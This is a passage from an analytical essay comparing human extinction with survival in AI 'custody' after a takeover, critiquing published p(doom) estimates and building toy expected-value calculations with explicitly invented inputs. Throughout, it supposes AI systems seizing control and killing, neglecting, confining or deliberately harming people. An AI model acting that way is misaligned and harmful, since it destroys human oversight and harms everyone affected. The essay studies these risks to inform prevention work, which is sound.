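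This choice is reasonable for notes about fatalities, but it obscures the outcomes that matter most here. Some people in his 50% of "deaths" might be alive and suffering terribly. In principle, even his 25% chance of extinction includes a world in which every human is an unwilling upload who hates their existence.

Someone who spends fifty years in a shelter with untreated nerve pain would also count as one of Greenblatt's survivors, because they have not died and the AI has not altered them. Greenblatt acknowledges in another footnote that outcomes other than death can be "similarly bad or worse than death", but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. So we can't treat either his figure for deaths or his figure for survivors as an upper limit on worse-than-death outcomes.

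He gives an 8% chance that active motives, a category that includes threats, will cause many fatalities. Most of those could be ordinary killings, and the figure doesn't cover neglect, so it can't serve as an estimate of how likely survival worse than extinction is.

People also disagree about how to classify a scenario in which an AI lets everyone live out a normal life but prevents them from having children. Greenblatt defines extinction as all humans being dead within 300 years because of the takeover, which would seem to include this case. The commenter who gave the 50% figure does not count letting people live a normal lifespan as killing them, even if civilisation then ends. The commenter also excludes an AI that freezes everyone's brains and revives them later.

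Soares counts far more outcomes as death. If an AI consumes people's bodies and an alien buyer later runs copies of their minds, he considers those people to have died and then had what he calls an exotic afterlife. So he can be nearly certain that everyone will die and still think it plausible that some minds will continue in somebody else's zoo. If a copy is still the same person, counting the outcome as death offers little comfort to someone whose copy suffers there.

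### Surveys that ask about doom

Surveys often combine even more outcomes. According to a question page on Manifold, a prediction market, researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad outcome (e.g., human extinction)". Permanent torment would presumably count as extremely bad, so a researcher who expected it could give the same answer as one who expected a quick death. The Manifold market defines "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of disaster from AI, as the probability of human extinction or similarly bad outcomes.

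*Varieties of doom* argues that the shorthand p(doom) mixes outcomes less bad than death with others that are worse. Its author used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, but decided not to give one in public before being able to explain which outcomes it covered. The essay sorts doom into seven layers. In the mildest, machines do everything better than people, including friendship, and people wallow in their inferiority even if the AI is benevolent. In another, people get a basic income from the AI but might be able to afford only subsistence, and they never get the immortality some had hoped for. In a third, autonomous weapons kill people in wars faster than others are born. Because p(doom) can cover all of these outcomes, readers can't tell from it what someone expects to happen to people held in AI custody.

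In December 2025, an Effective Altruism Forum user tried to separate different meanings of "doom" in *Quick polls on AGI doom*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most tasks.) In the first poll, respondents saw a list of scenarios ordered from worst to mildest and chose the mildest one they would still call doom. The list began with "suffering catastrophe", followed by human extinction and then an AGI that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not consider disempowerment doom.

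The other polls asked for probabilities. Among twelve respondents, the median probability of mass loss of life if AGI is built was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, though only five to seven people answered that question. One respondent gave 60% for disempowerment and a much lower figure for catastrophe. Nobody was asked how likely a suffering catastrophe was, even though it was the first item on the list.

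A commenter objected that most scenarios between extinction and a good future are unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". The person who ran the polls replied that humans tolerate many species that are minor obstacles to them. If the commenter is right, custody would usually be short, which would limit how much anyone could suffer in it.

### Estimates that concern suffering

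Researchers who focus on s-risks have made more direct claims about suffering, but these mostly concern all minds, including future ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that nobody can confidently rule out AI scenarios with large amounts of suffering. This claim is a reason to take the scenarios seriously, but it would be equally true if their probability were 1% or 30%.

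Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that AGI under human control would, in expectation, result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. This estimate only compares the two futures, so someone could give the same answer while expecting horrific suffering in both or very little in either. Vinding cites it because people discussing a pause in AI development often assume that a human-controlled future would obviously be far better, whereas Tomasik is close to undecided.

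A participant in the online discussion mentioned earlier came closer to answering the question. They thought fates worse than extinction were much less likely than simple extinction or irrelevance, and also less likely than a flourishing future across the galaxy, which they considered improbable. But they gave no number, and they seem to have been thinking mainly of torture, not of people stuck in a bad shelter.

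The table shows what each main estimate measures and where a person who survived in a condition worse than death would appear in that estimate.

| Estimate | What it assumes | What it measures | Where a life worse than death would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | AI takeover | 25% extinction, 50% expected deaths | Some among the deaths, some among the survivors |
| Greenblatt's critic | AI takeover | 89% expected deaths | Among the survivors, unless the critic counts it as death |
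| Christiano, *But why would the AI kill us?* | AI takeover | About 50% for billions of deaths | Not separated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It | A rush to smarter-than-human AI | Everyone dying, "overwhelmingly more likely" | Possibly among the deaths, if it is an upload's life |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey, via Manifold | Advanced AI | 5% median for an extremely bad outcome | In the same category as extinction |
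| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | AGI | 15% median for mass loss of life | Not separated |
| Tomasik, via Vinding | AGI | 52% that human control means less suffering | Combined with the suffering of all other minds |

None of these figures is the probability that a person alive at the takeover would survive it and be worse off than if they had died. Subtracting one from another doesn't give that probability either, because their definitions and starting assumptions differ.

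### A calculation with invented inputs

We can still set out what such a probability would depend on. For a person alive at the takeover, let c be the chance that they survive into custody. For each route to a bad outcome, let r be the chance that a survivor's life mainly follows that route, and w the chance that such a life is worse than death and the person has no option to die. The probability of a worse-than-death outcome is then

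c × (the sum of r × w over all the routes).

The three sets of inputs in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The middle value of c matches Greenblatt's estimate, and the low one is close to what his critic's 89% would leave. The other inputs are invented. In the rows for the routes, the first number is r and the second is w.

| Input | Low set | Middle set | High set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival into custody (c) | 10% | 50% | 80% |
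| Neglect | 5%, 2% | 15%, 5% | 30%, 20% |
| Wrong preferences about humans | 2%, 2% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 30% |
| Experimentation | 0.1%, 10% | 1%, 20% | 5%, 50% |
| Deliberate harm | 0.1%, 50% | 1%, 80% | 5%, 90% |
| Confinement without end | 2%, 2% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 30% |
| Share of survivors for whom it is worse than death | 0.24% | 3.75% | 25% |
| **Probability for a person alive at the takeover** | **0.024%** | **1.9%** | **20%** |

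Each survivor is counted under only one route, so "confinement without end" means treatment that is otherwise decent but goes on too long. Survivors who are not on any route have tolerable lives, and they make up about 91% of survivors in the low set, 63% in the middle set and 20% in the high set.

For the middle set, the sum over the routes is

(0.15 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.20) + (0.01 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0375.

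Multiplying by 0.5 gives about 1.9%, or 1 in 53. With eight billion people alive at the takeover, that would be an expected 150 million people. The low set gives about 1 in 4,200 and the high set gives 1 in 5, more than 800 times the low figure.

We can see which inputs matter most by starting with the middle set and changing one group at a time to its low or high values.

| What changes | Result with low values | Result with high values | High result divided by low |
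|---|---|---|---|
| Survival into custody (c) | 0.38% | 3.0% | 8 |
| The chances of all five routes (r) | 0.38% | 5.3% | 14 |
| How often each route is worse than death (w) | 0.65% | 5.2% | 8 |
| Only the chance of deliberate harm | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.3 |

The number c has the largest proportional effect of any single number because it multiplies everything else. The chance of deliberate harm has the second-largest effect, even though it is only 1% in the middle set, because almost every life on that route is worse than death. Together, the chances of the five routes matter more than c.

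Between the low and high sets, c changes the result by a factor of 8, and the other inputs together change it by a factor of about 100. Yet the arguments about Greenblatt's estimate are almost entirely about c. Even if everyone agreed that half of humanity would survive a takeover, the result could still range from 0.12% to 12.5% on these inputs.

### Survival and treatment are connected

Changing only c, the chance of survival, can mislead because whatever keeps people alive also affects how they live. Suppose c rises from 50% to 80% in the middle set. If the extra 30 percentage points come entirely from kind AIs, those survivors are fine and the result stays at 1.9%. If they come entirely from AIs that keep hostages and harm them, the result rises by 0.30 × 0.80, or 24 percentage points, to about 26%.

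A higher estimate of survival does not by itself imply a higher or lower chance of outcomes worse than death. That depends on why the person making the estimate expects people to survive. Greenblatt puts a lot of weight on AIs that care at least slightly, while the reader of his notes expects most survivors to owe their lives to aliens. Using the same chances for each route with both of their survival figures in the formula would therefore be a mistake.

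The formula also doesn't account for how bad outcomes are spread across people. In the middle set, a neglected life has a 5% chance of being worse than death. That could mean that 5% of neglectful AIs make life intolerable for everyone in their shelters, or that every neglectful AI leaves 5% of people in untreated pain. Each person's risk is the same either way, but a neglectful AI would probably harm nobody this badly in the first case and would certainly harm some people in the second.

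All three results assume that a takeover happens. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a takeover would divide them by ten, making the middle result about 0.19%. The formula leaves out people born in captivity, simulated people created after the takeover, and anyone who could refuse further life but suffered for a while first.

### Whether to trust such numbers

The inputs on routes and treatment and the results do not deserve much trust, because the inputs are invented and slightly different numbers would have been just as easy to defend. Even people who have thought about survival for years change their estimates considerably. The commenter in the *But why would the AI kill us?* thread who began with a 50% chance of more than 99% of people dying later said it felt more like a third "today", and eventually settled on 20%. These changes came from further thought rather than any experiment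 or event.

Averaging many people's guesses doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that surveys of somewhat similar groups, each with a decent number of participants, had produced quite different estimates. The commenter suspected that one survey had attracted people with high estimates or encouraged higher answers than usual, but could not say why. Wording may also matter. Manifold's summary of the 2022 survey gives a median of 5% for the question about extremely bad outcomes and 5–10% for human extinction, even though extinction is supposed to be one example of an extremely bad outcome.

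Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. Suppose someone's values for c, for the routes and for how bad the routes are might each be wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 7. But a gloomy person may well overestimate all three, which could make the product 27 times too high. Someone who finds the whole subject absurd could underestimate all three and get a product 27 times too low.

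The calculation is more useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent. The result can never be greater than c, since a person must survive the takeover to have a life in custody that is worse than death. Someone who thinks that fewer than 1% of people would survive therefore can't also think that any given person has a 5% chance of such a life, unless they count some uploads or altered people as dead in the first estimate and alive in the second. Some people who expect extinction but also worry about digital torment may well be doing this.

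Anyone who thinks half of humanity would survive, and that each person has a 10% chance of a life worse than death, has to believe that one survivor in five would have such a life. They should be able to say which route would affect that many people and why the AI would not let them die. Neglect could plausibly affect that many, but it usually leaves people some way to refuse further life. Deliberate harm would remove that option, but it would require an AI with unusual motives.

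Future polls could replace the question about the probability of doom with two others: what share of people would survive a takeover, with uploads counted separately, and what share of the survivors would have been better off dying. The answers would still be guesses, but people could find out whether they disagree about survival or about what comes after it.

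## How the bad cases change the comparison with extinction

Whether custody is better than extinction depends on what share of survivors would have been better off dying, how much those people would lose by surviving, and how much the other survivors would gain. A small chance of terrible treatment can outweigh a large chance of a tolerable life, but only if the treatment is bad enough or lasts long enough.

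### The break-even probability

Set the value of dying in the takeover at zero. Suppose the rest of a survivor's life is worth G in total if custody is tolerable and −B if it is bad, and let p be the chance that it is bad. In expectation, custody is then worth

(1 − p)G − pB.

This equals zero, the value of dying, when

p = G/(G + B).

This value of p is the break-even probability. Custody is better than death in expectation if the chance of bad treatment is below it, and worse if above it.

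The table takes a year of tolerable custody to be worth 0.3, on the scale where a healthy year is worth 1.

| Tolerable custody | Bad custody | G | B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year for 50 years | −1 a year for 50 years | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| 0.3 a year for 50 years | −10 a year for 50 years | 15 | 500 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 a year for 50 years | −10 a year for 5,000 years | 15 | 50,000 | 0.03% |
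| 0.3 a year for 5,000 years | −10 a year for 5,000 years | 1,500 | 50,000 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 a year for 50 years | −10 a year for 1 year | 15 | 10 | 60% |

A year worth −10 cancels out ten healthy years, or about 33 years of tolerable custody. Health economists' standard questions can't produce a value that low, but someone who would give up ten healthy years to avoid one year of agony is in effect valuing that year at −10.

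In the third row, bad custody lasts a hundred times longer than in the second, and the break-even probability falls to about a hundredth of what it was. In the fourth row, tolerable custody lasts 5,000 years too, and the probability returns to 2.9%. To see why, let g and b be the yearly values of tolerable and bad custody (ignoring the minus sign), and let T and U be how long each lasts. Then

p = gT/(gT + bU).

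If T and U are equal, they cancel out and the break-even probability is g/(g + b), which is 0.3/10.3 whether custody lasts fifty years or five thousand. Lengthening both kinds of custody equally increases the possible gain and loss but doesn't change whether custody is better than death. The break-even probability falls only if bad custody lasts longer than tolerable custody.

So anyone who relies on the 0.03% has to explain why only the badly treated would live for 5,000 years. This could happen if a hostile AI kept its victims alive while a milder one left human ageing alone. But an AI that tried to prevent every death would presumably extend the tolerable lives as well. The badly treated could also have shorter lives than the others, as in the last row, because neglect often kills and some AIs might let people refuse further life.

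Bad custody would also vary. Suppose that nine in ten of the bad lives are worth −1 a year for 50 years, and the tenth is worth −10 a year for 5,000 years. The average loss is

(0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 50,000) = 5,045,

which puts the break-even probability at about 0.3% if tolerable custody is worth 15. The worst tenth of the bad lives accounts for 99% of the loss, so it matters a great deal whether such cases are really possible and how often they would occur.

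These figures should be compared with the share of survivors who are badly treated, because people who die in the takeover aren't in custody. In the middle set of invented inputs given earlier, that share was 3.75%. If bad custody lasts 50 years and is worth −1 a year, custody is worth +12.6 to the average survivor, but if bad custody is worth −10 a year, the average falls to −4.3. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether it would be better to survive, because one of them thinks the worst treatment would be ten times as bad.

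### Whether the bad cases are too rare to matter

In the online discussion of fates worse than extinction, the participant who thought them very unlikely also made a rough expected-value argument. They gave extinction, which they considered the most likely outcome, a value of zero, and thought the chance of a hugely positive future across the galaxy far outweighed the bad cases.

This argument scores extinction at zero, so extinction adds nothing to the total despite its high probability. The bad cases are therefore small only in comparison with the galactic future, which humanity would presumably reach by avoiding a takeover. After a takeover, the good outcome that could offset the bad cases is usually a tolerable life in custody, which is worth far less.

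Moderately bad treatment would not make custody worse than death overall if it were rare. If the worst that could happen were fifty years at −1, more than a fifth of survivors would have to suffer it before custody became worse than death, and few people expect that. If the treatment were ten times as bad, the share would have to stay below 3% for custody to remain better than death, so anyone who calls the bad cases improbable needs to say roughly how improbable they are.

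### Whether long good lives balance long bad ones

People discussing uploads online have disagreed about how to weigh good and bad lives when both get longer. One argued that if torture could last a billion years, a person also has a billion happy years to lose. Another replied that they were risk averse, and would rather face a 50/50 gamble between a hundred happy years and a hundred years of torture than the same gamble with a million years of each.

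The point about the billion happy years is correct under the formula. The preference for the shorter gamble can be explained without any special aversion to risk. If a happy year is worth +1 and a year of torture −10, the gamble with a hundred years is worth −450 and the one with a million years is worth −4.5 million, so both are bad bets and the longer one is worse. With a low enough chance of torture, both would be good bets and the longer one would be better.

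The participant who preferred the shorter gamble also said they would rather have a 50% chance of ten years of torture than a 10% chance of fifty. Both gambles average five years of torture, so this preference suggests that each further year is worse than the last. If that is right, making the bad and tolerable lives longer by the same factor changes the break-even probability. Suppose the badness of torture grows with the square of its length, while the value of tolerable custody grows in proportion to its length. Making both a hundred times longer then lowers the break-even probability from 2.9% to about 0.03%. Lengthening only the bad lives would have the same effect if badness grew in proportion to length.

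Adaptation would have the opposite effect. If captives got used to their condition, later years would be less bad than earlier ones, and longer captivity would look better relative to death. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger over centuries, and the answer might be different for pain than for boredom.

### Giving extreme suffering priority

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness or other good things. A simple way to represent such a view is to multiply the bad outcome by a weight k, so that

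p = G/(G + kB).

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, bad things such as suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. For fifty years at −1, a weight of four lowers the break-even probability from 23% to 7%, and a weight of ten lowers it to 2.9%. For fifty years at −10, the same weights give break-even probabilities of 0.7% and 0.3%.

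If −10 reflects how many healthy years someone would give up to avoid a year of agony, it already includes their judgement of how much suffering matters compared with happiness. Multiplying by ten again would count that judgement twice, unless there is a further moral reason to prevent suffering beyond how the person who suffers would weigh it.

One possible reason is that the good and bad outcomes would go to different people. A person might accept a 3% risk of agony for a 97% chance of a decent life. But if 3% of survivors are in agony, they gain nothing from the decent lives of the other 97%, and they may never have agreed to this. The expected values are the same in both cases, yet it seems reasonable to object more strongly to the second.

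Some views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On those views, k is in effect infinite and the break-even probability is zero, so any chance of extreme suffering makes custody worse than extinction. This is hard to accept, because a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single survivor would suffer extremely would then outweigh good lives for billions of people. Everyone alive today runs some risk of extreme pain, and most people don't think that risk outweighs the good in their lives.

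Such views also need a threshold at which suffering becomes extreme. Enough happiness could then outweigh a century of pain just below the threshold but not a minute of pain just above it. Giving extreme suffering a large but finite weight avoids both problems and still gives the worst cases most of the influence on the comparison.

People who prioritize s-risks compare work on preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. Some possible futures are wonderful and some contain vast suffering, so the more weight someone gives to suffering, the less attractive that work looks. They also point out that many unlikely routes to suffering can add up to a substantial probability. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%.

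Most of these routes require an AI that keeps people alive and cares little about their pain, so they are not independent. Unlikely routes to good outcomes can also add up. The lottery argument is more persuasive, but its advocates do not conclude that people should welcome extinction. They recommend cooperating with people who want humanity to survive, partly because moral views differ and partly because both groups have more influence together.

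### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If bad custody is worth −10 a year and lasts a million years, while tolerable custody is worth 15 in total, the break-even probability of bad custody is about 1 in 670,000. This probability keeps falling toward zero as the torture gets longer, which raises the question of whether a chance that small should determine any decision.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how badly this kind of reasoning can go. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the promise is true. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet even though the mugger is almost certainly lying.

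In an earlier version of the story, the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Pascal can deal with this version by committing to ignore all blackmail, but this policy doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward. It wouldn't deal with the bad cases of custody either, because only some of them involve threats, and people who have already lost control of the world have nothing left to withhold.

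Pascal has a better defence, which he uses earlier in the conversation and then drops. When the mugger raises a modest offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal thinks he is less likely to be paid, because he doubts the man has that much money. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is no more persuasive than a smaller one.

The expected harm also depends on how quickly the probability of bad custody falls as its length increases. If custody lasting about 1,000 years is a tenth as likely as custody lasting about 100 years, the two contribute equally to the expected harm. If it is only a hundredth as likely, it contributes a tenth as much, and if the probability keeps falling at that rate, even longer periods soon add very little. The probability may not fall that quickly, because an AI that has kept someone alive for 1,000 years has already solved the problems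 of ageing and accidents and needs no further breakthrough to continue for another 1,000.

One way to block the argument is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that in cases like Pascal's, anyone who maximizes expected utility will very probably end up much worse off for no benefit.

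The rule of ignoring very small probabilities is hard to apply to a takeover. Suppose each of eight billion survivors had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being tortured. Each might reasonably ignore a risk that small, but about 8,000 people would almost certainly be tortured, and someone deciding for everyone could hardly ignore that. The rule's result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. A 1% chance of terrible custody might consist of 10,000 detailed scenarios with a one-in-a-million chance each, and dismissing them one by one would dismiss the whole 1%.

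Wilkinson (2020) defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any tiny probability and any modest good, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. In his opening example, a fanatic would rather spend $2,000 on research with a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives than on bednets that will definitely save one life.

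One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. If every step is an improvement, after about 14 million steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a million, and the gamble is still better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that a critic could avoid this conclusion by denying that every step is an improvement.

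Wilkinson thinks the critic then faces worse problems. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either rank some gambles differently even though they have the same structure, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Their choices may also depend on distant events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

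This last point matters more for custody than the rest of the debate does, because many of the probabilities involved are not tiny. Someone who treats a 1% chance of fifty years of agony as zero is making the same mistake as the people judging the operation. If bad custody is worth −10 a year, a 1% chance of fifty years of it lowers the expected value of survival by 5 points, a third of what tolerable custody is worth.

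Monton also argues that people make too few decisions in one lifetime for their gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. This reply seems fair when thousands of donors are choosing between charities, but it is less convincing for a takeover, which would happen to everyone at once and could not be repeated.

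In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, one reasonable person could let a remote chance of torture count heavily against custody while another gave it limited weight.

The debate mostly uses examples with enormous benefits, but it also applies to harms. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* includes "negative" versions of the problem, in which the payoffs are bad. Some people find it more natural to worry about a tiny chance of disaster than to gamble on a tiny chance of paradise, but the formal arguments apply equally to both.

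Anyone who counts tiny chances of vast harm against custody must therefore also count tiny chances of vast benefit in its favor. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion years at −10 lowers the expected value of survival by 10,000, and the same chance of ten billion years at +1 raises it by 10,000. The comparison then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is slightly larger, and nobody can estimate either well enough to tell.

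The two sides do not balance for everyone. Someone might think that the value of a happy life approaches a limit as the life gets longer, while the badness of suffering has no limit. For that person, even a remote chance of endless torture could make extinction preferable. But that conclusion would depend on their claim about value, not only on the size of the stakes.

### Dying is not always worth zero

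The formula gives extinction a value of zero because the dead do not suffer. Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish being extinct from going extinct, and going extinct could be dreadful. An AI might kill everyone instantly and without warning, or it might release several diseases while power, food supplies and hospitals failed. People who knew that nobody would be left could suffer further because they could not take comfort in others living on.

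If dying in the takeover involves suffering worth −D, the break-even probability becomes

p = (G + D)/(G + B).

The change is usually small. Starving for two months at −1 a year gives a D of about 0.17, which raises the 23.1% in the table's first row to 23.3%. Dying over a month at −10 a year raises the 2.9% in the second row to 3.1%. Two years of collapse at −1 a year would raise the first row's figure more, to about 26%.

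Survivors would go through much of this too. In a takeover that killed half of humanity, they might be injured, terrified and bereaved before custody began. D should include only the suffering that the dead undergo and the survivors avoid. If survivors went through more of it than the dead did, D would be negative and the break-even probability would fall.

Extinction also doesn't guarantee an end to suffering, because the AI could still run simulated minds. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research exclude most of these minds, which makes sense for counting deaths, but a full comparison of the two outcomes has to include them.

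If the AI would run the same simulations whether or not humans survived, they cancel out of the comparison. But an AI with preferences about humans could be more likely both to keep living people and to simulate others. Alternatively, an AI with living subjects might need fewer simulated ones. For anyone who gives simulated minds equal weight, even a slight difference in how they fared could matter as much as the survivors' entire future. If tolerable custody is worth 15 years of healthy life to each of eight billion people, it is worth 120 billion years in total. Spread over the 10¹⁶ minds that a billionth of a single star's capacity might support, that is about six minutes of healthy life per mind.

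On some moral views, the loss of all future generations also counts against extinction.

None of this would justify causing extinction. Even among people who think a world without humans would be better, most reject killing anyone to achieve it. The break-even probability compares what might happen to people after a takeover, which nobody should want.

### What it changes in practice

Greenblatt thinks disagreements about how many people would die in a takeover are not "very action-guiding". On typical worldviews, he says, people should act much the same whether they expect 25% or 90% of people to die, and whether they think extinction is 10% or 90% likely. Humans would lose control in any case, and the long-run future would probably be much worse than it could have been.

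He doesn't say the same about outcomes worse than death, but the conclusion seems to hold for work that prevents takeovers. Suppose a person's remaining life under human control is worth 40, or 0.8 a year for fifty years. Preventing a takeover then has a large benefit whether they would have died or survived in custody. It gains them 40 if the takeover would have killed them, about 27 if they would have survived into custody worth an average of +12.6, and about 44 if custody would have been worth −4.3.

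The distinction matters more for measures that help people survive a takeover without making one less likely, because these could be good or bad depending on how the AI would treat the people they save. Raising a person's chance of survival by 10 percentage points would be worth about +1.3 to them if custody averages +12.6, but about −0.4 if it averages −4.3.

Whether the bad cases count against saving lives also depends on what threatens those lives. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, perhaps through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they did not stop a takeover in the long run. Such measures might include stockpiles of medicine and protective equipment. Survivors of a failed attempt would still live in a world run by humans, at least for a time, so the bad cases of custody are no argument against saving them.

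It is less clear that giving an AI a weak preference against killing people would help. It might mainly replace some extinctions with survival under the control of an AI that cared whether people were alive but not how they lived. A preference for respecting what people want would be safer, if developers could instil it, because it would cover how people are treated as well as whether they survive. Other design choices involve a similar trade-off, such as keeping detailed accounts of human values out of early AIs in case something reverses their goals.

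MacAskill argues that a world that needs saving from a catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so its future will probably be worse than average even if it is saved. The same could apply to human survival under AI control. The people whom a measure only just saves may live under AIs that barely care about them, and may be treated worse on average than people who would have survived anyway.

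His own framework doesn't compare custody with extinction. It divides the task of improving the future into "surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent loss of control, and "flourishing", which means improving the futures in which humanity avoids them. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10% as good as it could be, removing all the remaining risk would add 2% of the best possible value. Making that future as good as possible would add 72%. These figures count both misaligned AI takeover and extinction as roughly zero. That may be accurate for the whole future of the universe, but it leaves out whether the people living under AI control are treated well or tortured.

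If that difference matters, improving treatment can be worth more than increasing survival. If bad custody scores −10 a year for fifty years, moving two in every hundred survivors from bad to tolerable treatment would gain the average survivor about 10 points. If it scores −1 a year, the same change would gain only 1.3 points.

Someone might have to choose between preventing takeovers and improving custody. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, half of all people would survive one, and 3.75% of the survivors would be badly treated. A measure would halve that 3.75% but raise the chance of a takeover to 11%. If a year of bad custody is worth −1, the measure lowers the value of an average person's future by about 0.3. If a year of bad custody is worth −10, the measure raises that value by about 0.1. A gain that small, based on invented numbers, would be a poor reason to accept a real increase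 in the chance of a takeover.

People who agree that the bad cases matter still disagree about whether to work on them directly. MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority, partly because reliable ways to reduce s-risks are hard to find. He says many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about what would help. He is far from certain of his ranking, however. Others argue that avoiding a broad class of terrible futures should be easier than reaching one of the few excellent ones, and that so few people work on the problem that there may be useful things nobody has tried.
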